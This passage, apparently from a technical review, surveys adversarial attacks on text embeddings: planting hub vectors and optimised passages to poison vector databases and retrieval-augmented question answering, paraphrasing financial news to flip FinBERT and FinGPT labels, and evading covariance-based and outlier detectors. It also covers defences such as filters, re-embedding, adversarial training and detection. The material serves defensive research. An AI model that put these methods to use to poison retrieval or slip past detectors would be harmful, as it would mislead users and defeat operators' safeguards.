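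Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem for Gaussian data with any covariance matrix. The centroid is probably closer to a given stored vector than any other stored vector is if

- (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), the effective number of dimensions that carry variance, is large compared with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors
- tr Σ divided by the largest variance is also large, so that no single direction dominates.

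When variance is equal in every direction, the exact condition guarantees this with 95% probability from about 440 dimensions for a million stored vectors, and from about 240 for a hundred. An inserted vector is more likely to be nearest in a smaller group because fewer other vectors could be nearer. The attack therefore sorts the stored vectors into clusters with k-means, then puts a few vectors close to the centre of each, with a little random noise.

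The theorem is compatible with the finding that anisotropic encoders are easier to attack, even though strong unevenness in Σ makes the centroid a weaker hub, because the two results concern different forms of anisotropy. The average cosine between random texts mostly reflects the shared offset, while the theorem's conditions concern the spread around it. An encoder can therefore have a large offset that helps one attack and an uneven spread that hinders another.

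Li and colleagues measured the share of top-ten places that planted vectors occupied, which is a stricter measure than top-ten success. With 1% of the database planted around one global centre, the share was about 30%. With cluster centres, they report roughly 80%, but their detailed results vary widely. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, the share was 65–81% depending on the encoder and the type of index. On MS MARCO it was 55–58% for Contriever but only about 30% for the newer encoders BGE and GTE. At least one planted vector reached the top ten for 46–95% of queries.

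A rate of 1% is large compared with the other attacks. On MS MARCO it means about 88,000 vectors, while GASLITE uses ten passages. The rate needs to be this high because most clusters held 500 to 1,000 vectors, so 1% puts five to ten planted vectors in each, about enough to fill a top ten. Raising the rate to 1.5% added less than half a percentage point, and lowering it to 0.1% cut the share from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO.

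Li and colleagues also used the vectors to poison the database behind LongRAG, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions. The attack was weaker on three older collections of vectors that had 96 to 128 dimensions and did not come from modern text encoders, taking only 11–26% of places in the search results.

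Requiring vectors to have length 1 does not hinder the attack, because a centroid and its rescaled version get the same cosine scores. A distance test would catch the global centroid only if it flagged vectors unusually close to the mean as well as those too far from it.

### What the attacker needs to know about the database

An attacker can still do well without knowing the full contents of the database. The table shows the share of top-ten places that planted vectors took with Contriever embeddings, before and after applying a filter that Li and colleagues designed.

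| Collection | Full copy of the database | 10% of the database | Public queries only | Full copy, after the filter | Public queries, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 61.9% | 93.4% | 7.1% | 91.9% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 26.4% | 81.5% | 1.6% | 68.1% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 19.3% | 39.0% | 1.5% | 17.4% |

In the attack from public queries, the attacker collects questions from other public datasets, embeds them with the same encoder and places vectors at the centres of the resulting clusters, without using the database. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions this works better than an attack with access to the whole database, because queries are short and mostly phrased as questions, so their embeddings occupy a somewhat separate region from those of documents. A new question is therefore closer to the centre of a cluster of questions than to the centre of a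 cluster of documents.

This attack uses the objective that Ben-Tov and Sharif derived, with direct writes and other people's queries. It took more than 30% of the places in the search results on 10 of 14 collections, including 98.3% on one about climate claims. It failed on the other four, where queries and documents had similar embeddings, with average cosines of 0.59 to 0.95. One of these was Quora, where both queries and documents are questions. On the largest collection that Li and colleagues tried, with 138 million documents, the attack using public queries took 82% of the places, and the attack using a full copy of the collection took 64%.

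Attackers can also change search results without access to the target by adding vectors to public datasets that come with precomputed embeddings. In three such datasets, including one with OpenAI embeddings, vectors planted at the cluster centres filled 71–76% of the places in search results.

### Defences against central vectors

Some defences transform the embeddings before the search to make hubs less likely. Li and colleagues tried three of them with Contriever. The best compromise was to subtract the mean from every vector and rescale the result to length 1. Planted vectors then took only 2–12% of top-ten places, but the search recovered only 59–77% of the results it should have found. Z-score normalisation, which standardises the embedding vectors themselves, kept 86–90% of the normal results, but planted vectors still took 65–83% of the places. The third, noHub, made normal search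 almost unusable.

The filter in the table works on the stored vectors instead. It samples a few from each cluster, uses each one as a query, and counts how often every stored vector appears among the nearest neighbours. It then deletes any vector whose count is more than twice the median, which is computed only over vectors that appeared at least once. With this filter, search retains about 95% of its normal results when the attacker has a full copy of the database. The filter mostly fails when the attacker places vectors among public queries, because the sampled vectors come from documents and are rarely near the attacker's.

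SeCon-RAG, an existing filter for retrieval-augmented generation, has the same weakness. It deletes vectors that are too close to the centre of a cluster, which in effect adds the lower threshold that a one-sided distance test lacks. It caught 98.3% of the vectors planted with a full copy but only 13.5% of those planted from public queries, because the attacker did not place the latter at the centres of document clusters. TrustRAG, which splits each query's top ten into two groups and discards the denser one, flagged 74% and 58% respectively. When seven or eight of the top ten are planted, however, it has few genuine documents left to return.

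One defence that the attack can't easily avoid is to discard the stored vectors and embed all the texts again, which removes any vector that didn't come from its text. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often, but they estimate that for 138 million documents it would cost $166 with OpenAI's small embedding model and $1,079 with its large one, or take more than ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Many operators could afford that as an occasional check. Re-embedding a random sample and comparing the results with the stored vectors would cost much less, and would probably expose an attack that needs 1% of the database. Neither measure would stop an attack like Ben-Tov and Sharif's, in which the vectors are the true embeddings of planted texts.

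### No test yet of a covariance limit

None of these attacks is limited by a covariance matrix in its main experiments, and none of the studies reports the Mahalanobis distances of its planted vectors. The attackers and defenders worked with length, fluency, clustering and neighbour counts. The Black-Hole work uses the covariance matrix only as a condition for the theorem. For now, the effect of such a limit on search results can therefore only be derived mathematically.

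A defender can't directly limit the perturbation δ = z − x of a newly planted document without knowing its original embedding x. The attacker does know x, the embedding of the message before optimisation, so it can be used to measure how far GASLITE moved the message. On MiniLM, which has 384 dimensions, the message's average cosine with the target query rose from 0.016 to 0.974. If the variance is equal in every direction and the mean is near zero, a query's scores have a standard deviation of 0.051, so the gain was 19 standard deviations. A perturbation needs a Mahalanobis length of at least 19 to produce this gain, or at least 6 if the query's scores have ten times the variance of the average direction.

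First place may not require such a large gain. Passages that contained copies of the query had an average cosine of 0.618 on MiniLM and reached the top ten for a third of the queries. Under equal variance, that is still a gain of about 12 standard deviations, far above a limit near 1. A tight covariance limit around the original message would therefore block the promotion of unrelated text if the defender could enforce it, but the defender can only compare the new document with the collection as a whole. If the variance is equal in every direction and the mean is near zero, all unit vectors are nearly the same distance from the mean, including one identical to a query's embedding.

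A covariance limit is more suitable when the attacker alters the vector of a document already in the database and the defender has kept a trusted copy. The document only has to overtake its neighbours. In the earlier example, raising a cosine by 0.02 was enough to swap the top two results. An increase of that size took a Mahalanobis length between about 0.2 and 0.6 in the 768-dimensional example. So the same limit that stops an unrelated advertisement from reaching the first page would let an attacker reorder results whose scores are already close.

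## How do these attacks change a classifier's decision?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the embedding crosses the boundary between two labels but the old label is still correct for the text. If the text's meaning has also changed, the new label may be correct. A covariance limit doesn't rule this out. In the Gaussian model, the covariance-limited attack moves an embedding along the line between the class means, which is also how an embedding moves when a review's meaning changes from favourable to hostile. The best-studied attacks on sentiment classifiers therefore use a second language model to measure and limit the change instead.

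### Rewording financial news

Leippold and Can Türetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, attacked two models that label financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They were FinBERT, the sentiment model that Liu and colleagues also attacked with ChameleonAttack, and FinGPT, a language model trained on several financial tasks. Some hedge funds trade on labels like these. The blogger tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure in the version published in 2026:

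- GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, keeping its meaning and its facts.
- The attacker scores each paraphrase by its similarity to the original according to GPT-4o, divided by its similarity according to the target model.
- GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is the same, and the attacker tries the three paraphrases with the highest scores.

Suppose GPT-4o gives two paraphrases a similarity of 0.95 to the original, while the target gives them 0.94 and 0.70. Dividing GPT-4o's similarity by the target's gives scores of 1.01 and 1.36. The attacker prefers the second paraphrase because it is very different from the original only according to the target. The attack doesn't use gradients or correct labels, but it does need the target's embeddings. Leippold and Can Türetken call it white-box, presumably for that reason, while tommijohnsen calls it black-box.

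On the Financial PhraseBank, a set of human-labelled sentences on which FinBERT was fine-tuned, the attacks reduced FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. FinBERT changed its label on 30% of the attacked sentences and FinGPT on 22%. On two other datasets, one of tweets and one of news, FinBERT changed its label on 54% and 50% of sentences, and FinGPT on a little over 40%.

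The successful paraphrases exploit three weaknesses in the models. Both models rely on verbs of direction, so a sentence in which profit "reached" a higher figure can lose its positive label even though it still gives the old and new figures. FinBERT also mishandles double negatives. It gives a positive label when a company "narrowed" its loss, but changes the label if the loss "fell". Finally, a single word can outweigh its context, as when sales expected "to fall between" two figures get a negative label.

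Under attack, FinGPT tends to switch to neutral, as it did on 35% of its positive predictions for the tweets. It switched from positive to negative less than 11% of the time. FinBERT more often switches to the opposite label, which would give someone trading on the labels a reversed signal instead of a missing one.

A trading system's exposure to attack depends on who writes its input. klementoninvesting points out in *tripping up sentiment indicators* that funds mostly use official news feeds, which an attacker would have to break into. But tommijohnsen notes that companies write their own announcements and could word them to suit the models. Borrowers also write their own loan descriptions, and Schwab and Kriebel (2026) found in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* that small, neutral changes to them can substantially alter a credit model's output.

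This kind of attack has become harder as classifiers have improved. *Sentiment Spin* (2023), an earlier attack from the same research programme, used GPT-3 to reword negative sentences from the PhraseBank, and the reworded sentences fooled keyword-counting classifiers almost 99% of the time.

### One model sets the limit, another takes the damage

The ratio used to choose the paraphrases compares how two models represent the same change, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's theory is based on the same comparison. In their terms, the proxy is the model that measures a paraphrase's distance from the original, and the target is the model that supplies the classifier's embedding. The limit η is the largest distance allowed.

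Each of their coordinates u measures how much of one kind of rewording to apply, and the original sentence is u = 0. For small changes the target's embedding moves by J_M u and the proxy's by J_P u, where the matrices J_M and J_P hold the rates at which each embedding changes with each coordinate. The squared distances are then

- uᵀAu for the target, with A = J_MᵀJ_M
- uᵀBu for the proxy, with B = J_PᵀJ_P.

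The attackability index λ* is the largest value of uᵀAu/uᵀBu, or equivalently the largest λ that solves Au = λBu. Displacement under a covariance limit leads to the same type of equation. A perturbation within the limit η can move the target's embedding by at most η√λ*.

The matrix B replaces the Σ⁻¹ of a covariance limit, so the same whitening works here. After the substitution v = B^(1/2)u, the limit is equally tight for every kind of rewording, and the only difference is how far the target stretches each one. The index is the square of the largest stretch. It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates alters A and B in the same way.

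To flip a label, the attacker has to move the score and not just the embedding. Let the classifier's weights w have length 1, and let γ be the margin, the distance from the embedding to the decision boundary. With G = J_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀ, the score can move by at most η√(wᵀGw), which is the earlier ε√(wᵀΣw) with G in place of Σ. A flip is possible in the linear model if

η√(wᵀGw) > γ.

The smallest limit at which the label can flip is therefore Z = γ/√(wᵀGw). Since λ* is also the largest eigenvalue of G, wᵀGw is at most λ*, so the condition η√λ* ≤ γ certifies that the label cannot flip, whatever the direction of w.

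Suppose one coordinate replaces the verb and the other reorders the figures. Per unit, replacing the verb moves the proxy by 1 and the target by 3, and reordering moves them by 2 and 4. The two edits' effects are at right angles in both the proxy and the target. Then A = diag(9, 16) and B = diag(1, 4), and the ratios of A's entries to B's are 9 and 4. Replacing the verb moves the target further for the same proxy distance, although reordering moves it further per unit.

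Let w = (0.6, 0.8) and G = diag(9, 4), with a margin of 0.5 and a limit of 0.2. The embedding can move by up to 0.2 × √9 = 0.6, which is more than the margin, so the certificate fails. But the score can move by at most 0.2 × √(wᵀGw) = 0.2 × √5.8 ≈ 0.48, so the label is safe. Flipping the label would take a limit of about 0.21, while the certificate covers limits only up to about 0.17.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small multiple of the identity to B, similar to shrinkage of a covariance matrix, so that the index stays finite when the proxy is insensitive to some kind of rewording. This makes the results depend slightly on the coordinates, but they stayed stable when the researchers varied the multiple a hundredfold.

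### What happened on 190 sentences

The experiment tested the theory on FinBERT, with a small sentence encoder from the MiniLM family as the proxy. It started with 200 sentences from the part of the PhraseBank on which all annotators agreed, and the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly were kept. FinBERT has three labels, so w was the difference between the weights for the correct label and those for its closest rival.

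The coordinates come from two sources. In the soft-token version, each token becomes a probability distribution over the vocabulary, as in GBDA, and the coordinates are 32 random directions in which these distributions can change. In the paraphrase version, each coordinate is the shift to a real paraphrase generated with Leippold and Can Türetken's attack. A median of 35 paraphrases were kept per sentence.

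| | Soft tokens | Real paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 190 | 185 |
| Median of λ* ÷ wᵀGw | about 112 | about 30 |
| The same ratio in distances rather than squared distances | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Attackable according to the linear model, at the largest limits | 76% | 97% |
| Flipped by a paraphrase that the search found | not tested | 39% |

The worst rewording can move FinBERT's embedding much further than any rewording can move its decision. The classifier's weights do point well away from the worst direction, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude, but nearly any weights would. FinBERT's embedding has 768 dimensions, and 32 coordinates can move it in at most 32 independent directions. For a randomly chosen weight vector, wᵀGw would average at most 32/768 of λ*, so the ratio of λ* to that average would be at least 24. The ratio of 30 for real paraphrases is about what chance would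 produce, so it isn't evidence that FinBERT is unusually hard to fool.

The certificate offers little protection. For a typical sentence, it holds only up to a tenth to a fifth of the limit at which the linear model first predicts a flip. If the predicted flip is at 0.3, the certificate covers limits up to 0.03 with soft tokens and 0.06 with real paraphrases. No paraphrase met a limit below about 0.25, so the certificate protects the sentence only from changes that nobody had found a way to write.

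The same thing happens with bounds on the share of all sentences that an attacker could flip. The bound based on λ* reached 100% almost immediately as the limit grew. A tighter one based on wᵀGw reached 100% at a limit of about 0.2, which is still too small to include the first real paraphrase. Both bounds are correct, but they rule nothing out at limits large enough to include real paraphrases.

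The soft-token certificate also covers only 32 random directions. A 20-token sentence has about 600,000 coordinates in this representation, one for each token in FinBERT's vocabulary at each position, so a more damaging direction could lie outside the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found similar patterns with 64 and 128 directions, which supports the overall pattern but doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case.

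### Why the search finds so much less

The linear model predicts that an attacker can flip the classifier's decision on 97% of sentences, but the search flipped 39%. It flipped 11% with four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence and 31% with 25. The rate was still rising when the search had used all the paraphrases, so 39% is a lower bound.

The gap is probably wider partly because the paraphrases barely cover the most damaging direction. Along that direction, the largest gap between neighbouring paraphrases typically spanned the whole permitted range at limits below 0.35, and 83% of it at larger limits.

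The linear model is accurate only for changes much smaller than a real paraphrase. With soft tokens, the predicted and actual changes in score agreed up to a distance of about 0.03, while real paraphrases begin at about eight times that distance. Beyond 0.03, the actual change was smaller than predicted because a weighted average of token vectors can't move outside the region that the vocabulary spans.

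The third reason is that the linear model can add and subtract paraphrase coordinates freely. It can, for example, add one paraphrase to half of another and subtract a third paraphrase. Some of these combinations barely change the proxy's embedding but still move the target's. Nothing guarantees that a sentence exists at such a point, so the 97% is a poor estimate of how many sentences an attacker could flip with more time.

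If a method flips none of 100 randomly drawn sentences, the defender can be 95% confident that it would flip fewer than 3% of such sentences, but a better method might flip many more. Choosing paraphrases with high similarity ratios seems to make a method better. The original attack flipped 30% of PhraseBank sentences by trying three such paraphrases, about the same share as 25 random paraphrases flipped here. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sentences and checks.

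All these figures probably make FinBERT look better than it would on new sentences, since they come from sentences it was trained on. If the classifier is fixed in advance, 190 sentences are enough to estimate the share of attackable sentences to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If its weights depend on the same sentences, the error bound grows with the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, the bound would require more than a million sentences for the same precision, even if its unspecified constant were only 1. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat FinBERT as fixed, which is reasonable for claims about PhraseBank sentences but not for claims about future news.

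### Does the index predict real flips?

The predicted flipping limit, Z, can help identify vulnerable sentences even when it is useless as a guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested whether sentences with a small Z are the ones whose labels real paraphrases flip. Given one sentence that flipped within the median limit and one that didn't, the first had the smaller Z 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rank correlation between Z and the distance to the closest paraphrase that flips the label was 0.58. They recommend using Z to rank sentences by risk rather than to predict exact limits.

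This is encouraging, but the test is easier than it looks, because the paraphrases that decide whether a sentence flips are the same ones that went into computing Z. Each paraphrase is one of the coordinates, and at that point the linear model reproduces its embeddings exactly. If a paraphrase at distance 0.4 flips the label, the model has to count a flip at 0.4 as possible, so Z can be at most about 0.4. (The small term added to B and the third label allow slight exceptions.)

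Every sentence's real flipping distance therefore had to lie above its Z, as it did. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute this to the levelling-off seen with soft tokens, but the way Z was computed is enough to produce it. A fair test would compute Z from one set of paraphrases and look for flips in another.

The experiments also don't compare Z with the margin γ alone. A sentence that FinBERT only just labels correctly will flip easily whatever the geometry around it, and Z is small when γ is small, so the experiments don't show how much the matrices A and B add.

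The sample size is also puzzling. The correlation is supposed to cover only the sentences that flipped, and the paper reports 184 of them, but 39% of 185 is about 72. The test may have counted flips beyond the limits used in the search, or included sentences that never flipped. Until that is clear, the correlation of 0.58 is hard to interpret.

### The model that measures meaning

This theory depends on the proxy. The limit η allows any change the proxy barely detects, and B describes the changes MiniLM detects, which may not be the ones a reader would notice.

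*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) gives the usual definition of a valid attack on a text classifier, which is that the classifier mislabels the altered text and the similarity between the original and altered texts is above a set minimum. Researchers often measure that similarity as the cosine between the two texts' sentence embeddings.

Cosine similarity can miss a reversal of meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that extra funding may be available. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. The corresponding distances between unit vectors are 0.28 and 0.20, so a limit of η = 0.25 would allow the negation and forbid the harmless edit. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to researchers defining similarity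 mainly by topic.

In the theory, a negation like this one has a small uᵀBu. A good sentiment classifier should react to it strongly, which makes uᵀAu large. The index is therefore high when the classifier responds correctly, and a classifier that ignored the word "not" would look safer. The matrices A and B contain no check on sentiment. Leippold and Can Türetken's attack includes one to guard against this problem, though GPT-4o both writes the paraphrases and judges them.

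Stricter limits on the altered text can make these attacks much less successful. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading synonym-swapping attacks. The swaps often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. The researchers then asked people which altered sentences kept their original meaning, and raised the minimum similarity thresholds to match those judgments. With the higher thresholds and stricter grammar rules, the attacks' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

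People also find it hard to preserve meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who changed individual words fooled a sentiment classifier about half the time, but only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment, so they produced valid attacks on about 29% of the texts. Modern language models may do better because they can rephrase a whole sentence instead of swapping single words. Frank and Afli (2025) checked generated paraphrases against human similarity ratings and found that they used different words but kept the meaning. That result is for general text, though, and in finance the meaning of a paraphrase can depend on whether "fell" refers to a profit or a loss.

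### Training on perturbed embeddings

The obvious defence is to train the classifier on perturbed inputs, and researchers began doing this inside the embedding space years before the attacks above. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, describe the basic method, AdvT-Text. It adds a second term to the training loss, which is the same loss computed after shifting the word vectors by

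d = εg/‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors. This is the worst norm-limited perturbation of a linear score, with the gradient in place of w. The limit ε is meant to keep the true label unchanged. The shifted vectors usually match no word, so nobody can read the perturbed text to check.

These perturbations were first meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and AdvT-Text did improve it. Barham and Feizi wanted perturbations that people could also interpret, so they kept only the largest shifts in each text and pointed each one at a single neighbouring word. On film reviews, a language model's average perplexity was 117.9 for the original texts, 119.0 for texts perturbed by their method, 122.5 for AdvT-Text, and 123.9 for Sato and colleagues' method, which mixes the directions to ten neighbours. Pointing shifts towards real words was therefore not enough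 to make the text more natural, and Barham and Feizi suspect that the mixing and the larger shifts were the cause.

Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to sentence encoders in *RobustSentEmbed*. They perturb both the token vectors and the sentence embedding, then train the encoder to keep a sentence's perturbed embedding close to the original and far from those of other sentences. They fine-tuned the encoder on seven classification and inference tasks and attacked it with five methods that edit words or characters. The table compares its average attack success rates with those of SimCSE, a standard way of training sentence encoders, and USCAL, an earlier adversarial training method.

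| Attack | SimCSE | USCAL | RobustSentEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTAttack | 75.5% | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| TextFooler | 72.6% | 56.7% | 37.1% |
| BAE | 70.2% | 53.8% | 34.3% |
| PWWS | 60.7% | 46.8% | 28.3% |
| TextBugger | 48.9% | 33.4% | 20.2% |

Attack success rates were about half those for SimCSE, and scores on ordinary similarity tasks rose slightly. On attacked similarity tasks, BERTAttack's success rate fell from 32% to 13%. The paper's introduction gives the starting rate as 72%, but the detailed results contradict this. These gains came from norm limits that treat every coordinate alike, regardless of how much normal embeddings vary along it. Rafiei Asl and colleagues did not try an ellipsoidal limit, which might do better or worse.

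All five attacks make small edits, and a defence against small edits may not protect against other kinds of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well defences carry over to other attacks. They studied dense retrievers, rerankers, which reorder search results, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. A reward model used to choose between two answers is in effect a classifier with two labels. They trained each kind of model in several ways, including with norm-limited shifts of the token vectors, HotFlip swaps and simple typing errors, and then attacked it with methods not used in its training.

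Defenses against one attack often failed against others. Training on shifted vectors and swapped words, for example, did not protect well against inserting an unrelated sentence or the query itself. Training models to give paraphrases similar scores added little robustness against the attacks Tamber and colleagues tried, but they did not test a paraphrase attack like Leippold and Can Türetken's, which this training seems suited to counter. Combining the other methods worked best and also made the models better at their ordinary tasks. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, because the models looked misleadingly robust when the attacker had fewer tries.

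## Do covariance-based detectors stop an informed attacker?

A defender can try to flag altered inputs instead of training a model to withstand them. Covariance-based detectors do this by measuring how far an embedding lies from normal ones. Attackers who know about such a detector usually get past it when they can change pixels or vectors directly. Getting past it with real text seems harder, though few studies have tested this.

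### Fitting a detector to text

The defender fits a mean (usually one per label for a classifier) and a covariance matrix to one set of normal texts, then sets the threshold on another. Using the same data for both steps can badly miscalibrate the threshold. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an image detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class that falsely flagged 77% of clean images when its threshold was set on the same images used to fit it.

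BERT's vectors vary so little in some directions that rounding errors can determine the distance. Yoo and colleagues address this with robust density estimation. Its first step, kernel principal component analysis, applies a nonlinear transformation and keeps the 100 directions that explain the most variance. This discards low-variance directions in which an attack might stand out, but the variance estimates there are apparently too unreliable to be useful.

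The other step deals with outliers in the training data, which stretch the ellipsoid and hide attacks. Suppose 99 values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the hundredth is 20. The variance of all 100 is about 5, so a suspicious value of 4 now lies only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset of training texts, slightly more than half of them, whose ellipsoid has the smallest volume. It then estimates the mean and covariance from that subset.

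Yoo and colleagues tested the detector in 2022 on 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. They compared it with a plain Gaussian fit, a perplexity filter and a detector that looks for rare words. The table shows the share of attacked texts each method detected while flagging 10% of normal texts, with BERT as the classifier. TextFooler and PWWS are attacks that swap words for synonyms.

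| Texts | Attack | Perplexity | Rare words | Plain Gaussian | Robust density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | TextFooler | 48.7% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 96.6% |
| News (AG News) | TextFooler | 75.7% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | TextFooler | 31.7% | 60.8% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | PWWS | 29.2% | 79.9% | 23.2% | 54.3% |

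Reducing the dimensions accounted for most of the improvement over the plain Gaussian. That step alone raised the detection rate from 86.3% to 96.3% on the IMDB film reviews and from 33.3% to 61.3% on the short sentences of SST-2. The detector had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing. The results on SST-2 may be weak because its texts are short, with a median of 16 words compared with 161 for IMDB.

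If one review in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 96.6% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest reviews will flag about 100 honest reviews for every attack it catches.

### Has detection improved since 2022?

Newer detectors often measure something other than distance from the mean. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) use the classifier's gradients to find the 20 words to which its output is most sensitive. They hide these words one at a time and measure how far each omission moves the embedding. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples of attacked and normal texts, then uses these measurements to classify the text.

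Hiding a word moved the embeddings of attacked texts about 1.9 times as far as those of normal texts. The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma hid random words, so the instability seems to affect the whole text. Choosing words by gradient still made detection more accurate, probably because the network's input also shows which words matter and where they are.

GPS classified 75.5% to 96.8% of texts correctly across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Five of the 18 results are below the "over 85%" that Tuck and Verma report. GPS beat both competing methods in all six tests against DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. In each of the six tests against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context, it beat only one of them. When trained on DeepWordBug, GPS had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.94 on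 that attack but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

Tuck and Verma did not include robust density estimation in their comparison, but a rough comparison is possible because half of their test texts were normal. Against TextFooler on film reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, robust density estimation caught 98.9% of attacks with 10% false alarms. That corresponds to 94.5% accuracy on a set like theirs, where GPS scored 91.9%. On AG News, the figures are 91.5% and 88.7%, respectively. The two studies attacked separately trained classifiers, so the difference may not be real, but these results don't suggest that GPS, the newer method, is more accurate. GPS also needs labelled attacks for training, while robust density estimation needs only normal text.

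Neither benchmark contains failed attacks, and Tuck and Verma did not test an attacker who knows about GPS.

### An attack trained to look normal

*DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) builds on two observations about ordinary attacks. The classifier is less confident about attacked texts, and these texts tend to have a larger Mahalanobis distance from the training data. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT's confidence was above 90% for most originals and below 60% for most texts altered by BERT-Attack, but the shift in Mahalanobis distance was hard to see.

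The DA3 attack trains a language model to propose replacement words, penalising both low confidence in the wrong label and a large Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. Among attacks in the text literature, it comes closest to working under a covariance constraint. However, the distance penalty is not a hard limit, and it applies to the altered embedding's distance from the mean rather than the length of the perturbation.

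They also propose a stricter way to count successes, in which an attack succeeds only if it changes the label and the detector misses it. Their thresholds flag about 1% of training texts. These are the results on BERT:

| Task | Attack | Changed the label | Also passed the confidence check | Also passed the Mahalanobis check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | TextFooler | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% |
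| | DA3 | 77.2% | 54.2% | 75.1% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | TextFooler | 97.6% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| | DA3 | 96.6% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Entailment (RTE) | TextFooler | 98.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| | DA3 | 98.5% | 72.1% | 86.1% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | TextFooler | 96.7% | 58.4% | 91.6% |
| | DA3 | 99.2% | 74.9% | 93.3% |

The last two columns each apply a single check. The Mahalanobis check did little even against TextFooler, which does not try to avoid it. On sentiment, it caught only 3.4% of TextFooler's successful texts. Yoo and colleagues' plain Gaussian detector caught 33.3% on the same dataset, but with ten times as many false alarms. On MRPC, the Mahalanobis check caught none of either attack's successful texts against RoBERTa. It did work against an older attack, A2T, reducing its success rate on BERT from 88.1% to 25.9% on entailment and from 40.3% to 11.8% on sentiment.

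Without the Mahalanobis penalty, the Mahalanobis check would have caught only 2.8% of DA3's successful texts on sentiment and 6.8% on grammar. With the penalty, it caught 2.7% and 3.4%. The confidence penalty mattered more. Without it, DA3 changed the label on 98.3% of the sentiment texts, but only 47.3% also passed the confidence check.

Some of DA3's successful attacks may have changed the text's meaning. Three judges compared 50 altered SST-2 sentences with their originals and rated how well the meaning was kept, giving an average of 0.71, where 1 means similar and 0.5 means ambiguous. TextFooler's texts averaged 0.66.

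### Attackers who know the detector

The clearest failure of a Mahalanobis detector against an informed attacker comes from images. Borji studied an attack that distorts a picture until people can't recognise it, while the classifier still labels it correctly. A Mahalanobis detector calibrated to 5% false alarms caught all of these pictures. When the attacker took the detector into account, the detector caught none, and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded. A detector fitted on different images also caught none, so the attacker only had to know what kind of detector was in use.

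Even against attackers who didn't know about it, the detector's perfect score depended on the classifier. It caught only 43–50% of adversarial images when the classifier was a vision transformer, a different kind of network from the one in the main experiment.

The GeoDetect detectors for image-text models show a similar decline. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report AUCs above 96% for the Mahalanobis version in most of their tests on image attacks, with a low of 81% for one attack on one model. Their main results for attackers who knew the detector cover two other scores. The AUC of the first, the distance to an embedding's nearest neighbours, fell from at least 96% to between 51% and 74% on the attacks it had previously detected well. The second, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy near an embedding, held up better, with an AUC that mostly stayed above 70% but dropped to 32%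 in one case. The researchers call the method robust, which is hard to reconcile with the nearest-neighbour results.

Their theoretical argument has a problem too. It relies on the same formula as the target-driven attack on chatbots, which pulls the embedding towards the origin. If the data are centred at zero, this lowers the Mahalanobis distance, which would make the attack harder to detect. The measured detection rates don't depend on this theory, but it doesn't explain them.

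Informed attackers also defeat outlier detectors on stored vectors. In a small test with 128-dimensional vectors, *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) found that two standard detectors had AUCs of 89% and 100% against random noise, but only 10% and 0% against an attacker with full access to the detectors.

### Documents that look harmless one at a time

Pathak and Sharma attack a check on incoming documents that they had proposed themselves. It keeps n test queries called sentinels. For each sentinel qᵢ it records τᵢ, the similarity of the tenth-best document in the clean collection. For a new document with embedding z it then computes

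h(z) = (number of sentinels with qᵢᵀz > τᵢ) / n,

the share of sentinels for which the document would enter the top ten. The check rejects the document if h(z) reaches a threshold that only 1% of normal documents reach. This is a way to stop hubs, the kind of vector on which the Black-Hole Attack relies.

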